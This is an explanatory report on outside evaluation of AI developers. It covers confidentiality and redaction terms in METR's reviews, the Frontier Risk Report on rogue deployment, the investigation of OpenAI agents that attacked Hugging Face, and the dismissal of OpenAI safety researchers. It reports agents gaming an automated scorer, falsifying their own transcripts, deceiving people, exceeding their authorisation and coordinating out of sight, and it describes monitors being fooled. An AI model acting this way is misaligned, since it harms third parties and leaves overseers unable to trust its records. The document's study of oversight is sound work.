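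METR asked for one change, a summary of evidence that Anthropic had redacted. The evidence ruled out a dramatic jump in capability, which mattered because the argument that Opus 4 was safe rested partly on its similarity to an earlier model. The published report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. METR thought it appropriate to keep the figures private, but told readers that these were the only redactions material to its assessment. It could not directly verify the estimates.

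METR's follow-up questions also led Anthropic to correct an error. Anthropic had indicated on its checklist that training put only negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. This mattered because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads its reasoning will then miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer seems to have been an honest mistake caused by poor communication inside the company. METR could not have discovered it by testing the model, and if METR had accepted the answer, as it accepted OpenAI's, the mistake would probably have gone uncorrected.

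METR tried to check other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen what their employer wrote. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the checklist. One interview is very weak evidence that the answers were right, but the method is promising because a company would find it hard to keep a false answer consistent across many private conversations. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage.

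The two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. It made no changes and agreed to link to METR's review. METR agreed that the risk was low but published its objections. It thought that Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad goals "instinctually", without revealing them in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic was too confident its tests would catch this. Anthropic let METR support this objection with confidential information. Citing the company's non-public answers, METR disclosed that the models had been under limited training pressure to hide such reasoning.

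An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explained that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is the purpose of a review. But readers couldn't see the earlier draft, so they couldn't tell which problems Anthropic had fixed by doing more work and which by rewording a claim.

METR dealt with this in 2026 by publishing two versions of its reviews. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. In May it did the same for a section of another Anthropic report, which argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. This time METR (2026) told readers to rely on the original review,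 because it described the report as METR had first received it.

That original review was clearly adverse. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

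A summary that METR "agreed the risk was very low" would therefore be accurate but very misleading. Readers who saw only the updated review might not have learned how weak the first argument was. Publishing both versions lets a company correct its mistakes while keeping the evidence of them public.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026. The report covered internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as of February and March. METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It assessed what the agents could do, whether they might try to cause harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

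METR was now assessing each company as a whole. Earlier evaluations had each covered one model around its release, but a company's staff may use a more capable model for months before the public sees it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access METR had to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to information about how staff used them. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

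METR and the companies had to negotiate how to publish conclusions that drew on so much confidential material. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised it on the agreements, which provided for a private report to each company as well as one public report on all four. As METR describes it, METR wrote the private reports first, and the companies could then approve the use of their non-public evidence. The approval covered evidence, and the public report summarised METR's own findings. The procedure had four steps:

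1. The company gave METR access to its models and to confidential information.
2. METR tested the models, analysed the information and wrote a private report for that company.
3. The company decided which pieces of non-public evidence METR could use in public.
4. METR set out its findings on all four companies in the public report, using the approved evidence, public sources and its own analysis.

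In a hypothetical case, a company tells METR that its monitoring software reads only 40% of what its agents do. METR puts the figure in the private report and concludes that an agent could probably cause harm unnoticed. The company can refuse to let METR publish the figure, but its right to approve evidence does not let it make METR write that the monitoring is good. Under the terms for OpenAI's single-model reports, by contrast, the company could have blocked both the figure and any conclusion that depended on it.

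A refusal could still weaken METR's report a lot. Writing that "the company's software misses most of what its agents do" would reveal roughly the fact that the company had asked METR to withhold, so METR would have to write something more general, such as that monitoring was inadequate in places. Readers would then have METR's judgement without the main reason for it, and the company could reply that METR had published no evidence.

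A company could also approve evidence for publication selectively. Suppose METR has ten pieces of confidential evidence about a company, six reassuring and four worrying. If the company approves all six reassuring pieces but only one of the worrying ones, the published evidence will be 6 to 1 in its favour, although METR saw 6 to 4. METR's conclusion might then look too pessimistic, even though every published fact was true. A redaction statement would help, especially if it covered whether the missing evidence was more worrying than the rest. METR's comments on materiality in the sabotage review served a similar purpose.

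Some refusals would be justified, because a precise description of what a monitor misses could help an intruder or a misbehaving agent evade it. A company that wanted to hide something would do better to withhold it from METR at the start, since METR can't draw conclusions from information it never receives. Approval rights therefore matter most for facts that a company shares in good faith and later regrets sharing.

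METR's staff couldn't make up for a refusal by speaking informally. In a February account of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) quotes an instruction to staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its responses, and they refer to it by an animal codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. These precautions give developers a reason to trust METR with sensitive material, but they also mean that few colleagues could notice if a finding became milder between the tests and the report.

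The public report still contained much that was unwelcome to the companies. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authorisation. METR also disclosed that one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic for several weeks, had disabled or fooled the company's monitors "with modest effort". It added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Anthropic must have approved at least some of this, so it did not use its approval rights simply to protect its reputation.

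METR says that the breadth of its access let it put bounds on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It still relied on the companies' statements for some facts. For example, it thought monitors could rely on a model's chain of thought partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The new procedure settled how METR could use confidential evidence in public, but it gave METR no general way to check what the companies told it.

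### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI published a general account of its terms for testers on 19 November 2025, the same day as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Testers must submit their research for approval, but the contract excerpts also limit how long some results stay secret. One excerpt defines a "non-public" model as one that OpenAI has not released by the tester's proposed publication date. Another allows testers to publish non-commercial research on results from the publicly available version. Under the same excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

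These limits help least with the most revealing tests, which often need a special version of a model, such as one without its usual safeguards, that OpenAI may never release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought. If METR's contract resembled the published excerpts, METR would have been free to publish its results from the final model once GPT-5.6 Sol was released, but not its results from the railfree version. A tester with deeper access may therefore learn more but be free to publish a smaller share of it.

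OpenAI's review includes a check for factual accuracy, while METR understood the review of its own reports to cover only confidentiality. Developers often know their systems best and can catch real mistakes, but accuracy is also what the two sides are likely to dispute when a result is bad. If a company must approve a draft rather than just comment on it, it can refuse until the evaluator gives in, without having to persuade the evaluator. METR says this did not happen in its case.

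OpenAI handled disagreement more openly when it asked outside experts to review its tests of gpt-oss, a model it planned to let anyone download. The experts examined OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes, and recommended changes, but did not run the tests themselves. In its own account of the review, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could see some of the criticism that had not persuaded the company.

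Ten days after the Frontier Risk Report, OpenAI issued guidance on what a good outside evaluation should contain. OpenAI wants reports to state which claim a test supports, which version of the model the evaluators used, how much computing effort they allowed, and how they looked for cheating and deliberate underperformance. These requirements are sensible, and meeting them would make it harder for an evaluator to exaggerate a result. But OpenAI makes them subject to security and confidentiality concerns, and the guidance does not discuss who decides what is confidential or what happens when the two sides disagree. It also does not cover how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, one of the main subjects of METR's report.

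The guidance does affect how evaluators test. OpenAI asks those who measure capability to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own software for letting a model work as a coding agent. Six months earlier, METR had found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse with Codex than with METR's own set-up. The model's estimated time horizon was less than an hour with Codex and about 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's set-up, though METR had not been able to run both on exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who used only Codex might have made the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. OpenAI asks for Codex only as a minimum and tells evaluators to use the strongest set-up they can when measuring what a model is capable of, so the request is reasonable as long as they have time for both.

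The Frontier Risk Report did not change the terms for METR's evaluations of individual models. Five weeks later, in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its evidence included updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. In the June report, METR warned that future models might appear to behave better only because they had learned to evade monitoring. It said ordinary pre-release tests could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Any conclusion about this would depend heavily on non-public information, and OpenAI could have blocked it under the June terms.

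## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, about 700 of the agents being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Eight days later it agreed to let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behavior.

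Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. They published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. It includes a dated account of their visits, drafts and dealings with OpenAI, so readers can follow how the evidence and the text changed while the company was reviewing them.

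### What OpenAI let them investigate

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are sensible for a study of the attack alone, but they excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In practice, nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later.

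The agreement listed seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was a fair question, even though a developer might welcome an answer that blames the test. By one estimate, 30–40% of the programs that agents had to break into couldn't be broken into in the required way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

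METR had just published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thought the central questions were what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. OpenAI's terms let the researchers describe what the agents did and study their reasoning, but assess almost nothing that people at OpenAI had done. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how well OpenAI had investigated.

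As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free use of the developer's models. The researchers estimate they used about $400,000 in credits in six days. This arrangement let OpenAI affect how fast they could work. OpenAI limited how many tokens they could process per minute, and raised the limit from 40 million on the first visit to 180 million and then 400 million. It also gave them a version of its model without the hacking-content filters that had been interfering with the analysis. A less helpful company could have slowed the investigation badly without refusing a request.

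The outside researchers could study the logs only at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article syndicated in The Indian Express. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model may have been a wise precaution, but it ruled out experiments such as giving the model a solvable task to see whether it still cheated.

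### Two days that became six

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The researchers' evidence was mainly transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and posts from a message board the agents had set up. The researchers received most of the transcripts only on the third visit.

| Visit | Evidence available | State of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80 transcripts, then some 200 more; part of the message board, then all 1.2 million entries | no confident conclusions |
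| 5–6 August | the same 285 or so transcripts and the full message board | much expanded, with a warning that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 transcripts | based on a nearly complete record for the agreed dates |

OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a reasonable way to find the attack but a poor way to learn what all the agents were doing, because the search could miss agents that organised others or declined to take part. The researchers didn't receive the complete message board until late on the last day of the first visit. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from what they had.

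Two days later they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They also offered to continue with the existing data if they could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back to ask questions and continue their analysis.

On the second visit, the researchers tested how much they were missing. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only 3 of the 15. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 45% (a 95% interval by Wilson's method). OpenAI then ran a similar test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By that time the researchers had sent OpenAI a draft that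 listed the gap as a limitation.

In response, OpenAI invited the researchers back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple text search for agents that used the message board. They repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and most of the others to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

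The additional data changed the findings substantially. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Readers of a report based on the first two visits would not have known that the records were partly unreliable. Cotra said in the New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

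OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits. The researchers' written caveats probably also encouraged it to allow them, because without them OpenAI would have faced a published report that described most of the evidence as missing. But OpenAI could have refused any visit after the first, because the researchers had no right to return.

### How OpenAI's review shaped the text

The two sides agreed at the start that the researchers could publicly outline the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, so it could withhold most of what they had learned. It sent comments or cuts on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the researchers submitted six versions in all. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about the gap.

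The most visible restriction applied to raw chain of thought, the best evidence of why the agents acted as they did. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues chose the thirty they thought most important and paraphrased others, putting curly brackets around each paraphrase and angle brackets around any part they weren't sure they had understood. The brackets are a good idea, but the agents wrote in clipped jargon, and paraphrasing it means deciding what it says. The researchers left out one excerpt, about whether a new method of falsifying transcripts would fool the test's automated scorer, because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, though another specialist might have understood the original.

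In a redaction statement on the report's first page, the authors say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they mention in the text. They were in a good position to judge this because they had seen what OpenAI cut. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it, the authors could have changed the statement to warn readers that something was missing.

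METR and Redwood lacked this protection in another project with OpenAI that summer. Each sent one researcher to a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The terms of that review did not let them independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two projects overlapped by about two weeks, so the right to tell readers about cuts evidently depended on what the parties negotiated for each project.

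Readers can still work out a lot despite the marked cuts, as one estimate of missing data shows. Some agents' working environments had reset themselves, erasing part of the agents' activity from the transcripts. The investigators first put the loss at 7.5%, then decided that this was too high and settled on 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change, but readers can see both figures, and the test with 100 messages gave a result consistent with the lower one. Even a loss of 7.5% would hardly affect the main findings.

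The redaction statement covers only cuts that mattered to the authors' conclusions, and those conclusions answer seven questions that OpenAI agreed to. The authors marked one cut about how OpenAI trained and used its research model. If they had left it unmarked, the statement might still have been accurate, because the model's training was outside the scope. But those details could matter a great deal to someone wondering whether OpenAI's next public model might behave the same way. The statement also can't cover evidence that OpenAI never showed the authors.

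It doesn't cover rewording either. Wijk and colleagues say they corrected the text and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR had reported no change of tone after OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June. Some of the August edits were probably improvements, because the authors were still learning about the incident as they wrote. Until the third visit, for example, they mistook part of an agent's name for a phase of a project. But readers of the final version could not tell if a worrying finding had moved from the opening pages to page 60, or if a blunt sentence had become a cautious one.

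### The footnote about future invitations

The authors disclose another pressure in a footnote. They write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they want companies to have fewer reasons to keep quiet about serious incidents. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and this affected their "judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redactions. They say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope.

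The footnote combines two motives. METR has an interest in being invited back, which is a conflict of interest even though it took no fee. The concern about deterring other companies would apply equally to an investigator who never wanted another invitation. OpenAI admitted the researchers voluntarily, and if a harsh report persuaded other developers to keep outsiders away, the public might learn less about the next incident. This is a respectable argument for restraint, but it supports the same milder wording as METR's self-interest, so even the authors may have found it hard to know which motive was influencing them.

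Their assurance also covers less than their admission, because a judgement call could have affected which examples they included, how prominently they stated a limitation, or how hard they resisted a cut, all without altering a "substantive claim". They don't say which calls they mean, though they could have said how many concerned tone and how many concerned evidence they left out without revealing anything confidential.

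Readers therefore know the likely direction of the bias but not its size. They have good reason to trust the findings that embarrass OpenAI, because the authors published them despite the pressure. The compliments deserve more caution. In the same footnote, the authors call OpenAI "very forthcoming" and praise the precedent it has set. OpenAI may well have earned this praise, but people who hope to be invited back would also be expected to give it.

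The footnote is still valuable evidence about evaluators in general, because the pressure on them that Adan and colleagues describe is seldom recorded in writing. Three named researchers confirmed in a document that OpenAI reviewed before publication that concern about future access had influenced their choices.

### AI agents as readers of the evidence

The researchers could read only a tiny part of the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. Reading a million tokens of ordinary English takes roughly 50 hours, so three people reading fourteen hours a day for six days would get through about five million, which might be just one of the 1,300 transcripts. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often passed parts of the work to other agents. These "analysis agents" searched and classified the transcripts and produced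 well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers read selections from that analysis, many of the message-board posts, and chunks of transcript, most of which the analysis agents had chosen.

The analysis agents did the work of junior testers, and the three researchers supervised them. The researchers often had to accept the agents' conclusions because they couldn't read enough of the evidence to overrule them. In the Google Bard case, by contrast, the dispute was over whether a supervisor had wrongly overruled her reviewers.

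Many of those conclusions were bad. Greenblatt wrote in August that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). He also jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect other errors remain in the report.

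Some of the errors were systematic. The New York Times article in The Indian Express quotes Wijk as saying the AI analysis was above all "very credulous", meaning that it tended to accept the attacking agents' own view of events. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding label. The first analysis agent did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the incident, and its output suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. This second review made the analysis worse, and the researchers found the problem only through their own reading.

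Much of the report rests on "sweeps", in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour. The researchers ran twelve on the final set. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsified transcripts. The researchers found them in follow-up work and ran a separate sweep for them, but it also missed some cases they already knew about, so the count of 96 is a minimum. The results also depended heavily on definitions. According to the report, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while a footnote gives earlier estimates of around 50% based on looser criteria.

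The supervisors also ran short of time and say they could not read and use much of the analysis from three sweeps on the final data, which covered large joint projects, team structures, and attempts to evade security checks. The report may therefore have missed important findings in the analysis agents' output without anyone deciding to leave them out.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis created a further risk, because the model belonged to OpenAI, the company under investigation, and copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it might have lied in its analysis, and that reading about agents helping one another might have made it more inclined to do the same. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught them. A second reading by an unrelated model would have been a useful check. OpenAI could reasonably have objected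 to sending confidential logs to a competitor's servers, but an openly available model could have run on OpenAI's own computers.

The researchers' checks were strongest for numerical results. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. They also asked OpenAI for 20 exact times, and their estimates were within a few minutes of those times. For claims about what the agents were thinking, they relied mainly on spot checks. These were difficult because a short excerpt often made no sense without thousands of words of context.

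The findings are therefore not equally reliable. The figure of about 1,200 agents on the message board is close to the number of transcripts that matched a simple text search, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification. The least reliable finding, that agents rarely showed an interest in hiding their actions from people, is also among the most reassuring. It depends on a credulous model's ability to detect deception, which the investigators found to be weak. OpenAI's staff told them that the company's own unfinished scans had found nothing notable so far. The investigators acknowledge that they may have missed much clearer cases.

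### OpenAI's report of the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. It is less than half as long as the researchers' report but covers the period from May to July, including the attack on OpenAI's systems, the company's response and its plans for preventing a recurrence. OpenAI reviewed the researchers' drafts throughout August and says that their assessment informed its own analysis, but the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The terms of their work did not allow them to confirm its claims.

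OpenAI's own report contains some of the most embarrassing facts about its staff. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal system as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of that system. The company took the system offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

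OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, and it concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how significant the communication was. Other staff had identified the message board on 27 June, so that statement needs an outside check more than most. The date fell within the period the researchers had agreed to cover, but the company's response was outside their scope. OpenAI did hire advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

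The outside report is more informative about the agents' motives than OpenAI's account, which describes their actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. The researchers found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. A writer for the technology newsletter Platformer said this corrected a mistake he had been making about the attack since it became public.

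OpenAI also published less of the raw evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents and the messages they wrote to each other, some of which OpenAI staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. Even with the limit of thirty quotations, readers can learn much more about the agents' reasoning from the outside report.

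### The dispute over its independence

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, Greenblatt's own organisation, criticised the investigation's scope. He said in the New York Times article, which The Indian Express carried, that it covered only a small part of what had happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His case is strong, because a company that has lost control of its agents inside its own network needs outside scrutiny of its security and its decisions, and OpenAI had excluded both.

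Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, objected to secrecy as a justification, pointing out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also protect their intellectual property. Her comparison is a good answer to the claim that trade secrets make thorough investigation impossible, but a weaker criticism of the three researchers, who lacked an aviation investigator's legal powers. Mother Jones emphasised the six days and the reliance on AI analysis, and concluded that the result was "not exactly a complete study". The researchers would probably agree, since they put "brief" in the title and called their answers preliminary.

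The researchers' main defence is that the access was worth having. They saw over a thousand transcripts with unredacted chain of thought, questioned staff while OpenAI was still investigating, and received more data when they asked. Forlini reports that METR called this "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". OpenAI also called the collaboration an important precedent, and said it would use what it learned to support future investigations better.

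The researchers could have refused OpenAI's terms. A refusal might have embarrassed OpenAI into offering better ones, but it might also have left the public with only OpenAI's report and no outside evidence that agents had falsified their own records. Accepting was therefore reasonable, particularly because the researchers disclosed the terms so fully. Calling the result "independent" is harder to defend. The researchers formed their own judgements about the agents, but OpenAI decided which questions to allow, held the evidence, supplied the model used to read it and could cut the text.

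The value of the precedent depends on which parts developers copy. Another company could follow OpenAI's example by sharing raw transcripts and inviting investigators back when they find gaps, or by keeping its staff's decisions outside the investigation's scope. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI kept some control in the agreements with four evaluators that it announced that November, including the right to choose which employees Apollo Research could interview.

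## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers, and whom the law protects

On 1 October 2026, five weeks after the outside report on the Hugging Face attack came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had called for AI development to slow down. The three say OpenAI dismissed them for their contact with outside safety groups or for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that raising safety concerns played no part in the decision.

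The dispute matters to evaluators whichever side is right, because they rely on people like Korbak to tell them what evidence exists. Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to superiors and governments, not to outside evaluators.

### The leak inquiry

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel with about two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

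By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

Greenblatt was dealing with OpenAI's staff in two roles that summer. He was a METR contractor investigating the attack, with permission to read confidential logs. He was also a researcher campaigning about model design, and in that role he had no permission to see OpenAI's closely guarded designs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Korbak had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property.

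On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

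### What the two sides say

Each researcher reports a different explanation from OpenAI:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
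- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

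All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. In their open letter, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated with board members and top executives on outside contacts.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. NPR reported, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ), that OpenAI also said the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company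 had not approved Signal but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Both sides agree that OpenAI was looking for a leak, that some of the researchers used an unapproved app, and that Wang could open an executive's inbox. In the statements that reporters quoted, OpenAI doesn't deny that Korbak's job included talking to METR. It disagrees with the researchers about whether they broke its rules and whether their safety work influenced the decision to dismiss them.

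OpenAI has not disclosed which information it thinks they mishandled, who received it, or which policy it thinks they broke. The researchers say they never got a written explanation. The newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI mentioned a further breach in its statement without saying whether it had told the researchers what the breach was. Wang's case is particularly hard to follow. She says the access was the only reason she was given, but OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may object to something Wang did with what she read, but it hasn't said so.

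The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak calls them basic security practice, and they do protect confidential material if someone steals a phone. But the deleted messages might have cleared him and Balesni, or shown that OpenAI was right.

Both sides could also be telling the truth about Korbak. If OpenAI treats contact with an evaluator as an information-handling issue, it could dismiss him for how he talked to METR and still sincerely say that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what counts as raising a concern.

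Some evidence favours OpenAI. Its inquiry followed a news report about a secret it had good reason to protect. Employers seldom publish the details of a dismissal, partly because a former employee might sue. OpenAI had also tolerated much public criticism from these researchers. Korbak had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

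But OpenAI could have given each researcher written reasons without publishing anything. It also dismissed three prominent safety advocates on the same day for conduct that, by their accounts, had little in common. Either a wide inquiry or a search for excuses could turn up unrelated offences, and OpenAI's history made many outsiders suspect a search for excuses. In 2024 it had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That history is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it can't establish what the three dismissed researchers did in 2026.

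The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The three had feared that it might use the dismissals to abandon outside assessment altogether, but in November it announced agreements with four evaluators. The October press reports mention no lawsuit. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. Balesni said part of him hoped the dismissals were only the result of a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

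### Why evaluators need someone inside

An evaluator can ask only for evidence it knows about, and it depends on the developer's staff to find that evidence, as the Hugging Face investigators did with the missing transcripts. An inside contact can say which logs exist, what an internal code name means, and which colleague ran a test. The contact can also warn the evaluator when an official answer is wrong, as Anthropic's first answer to METR about its training was in 2025.

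The contact is also the person best placed to give away secrets, so a developer has good reason to control what he shares. Monitoring is easier if everyone uses an approved system that keeps a record. The record also protects the contact, who can use it to prove what he said and that he had permission to say it.

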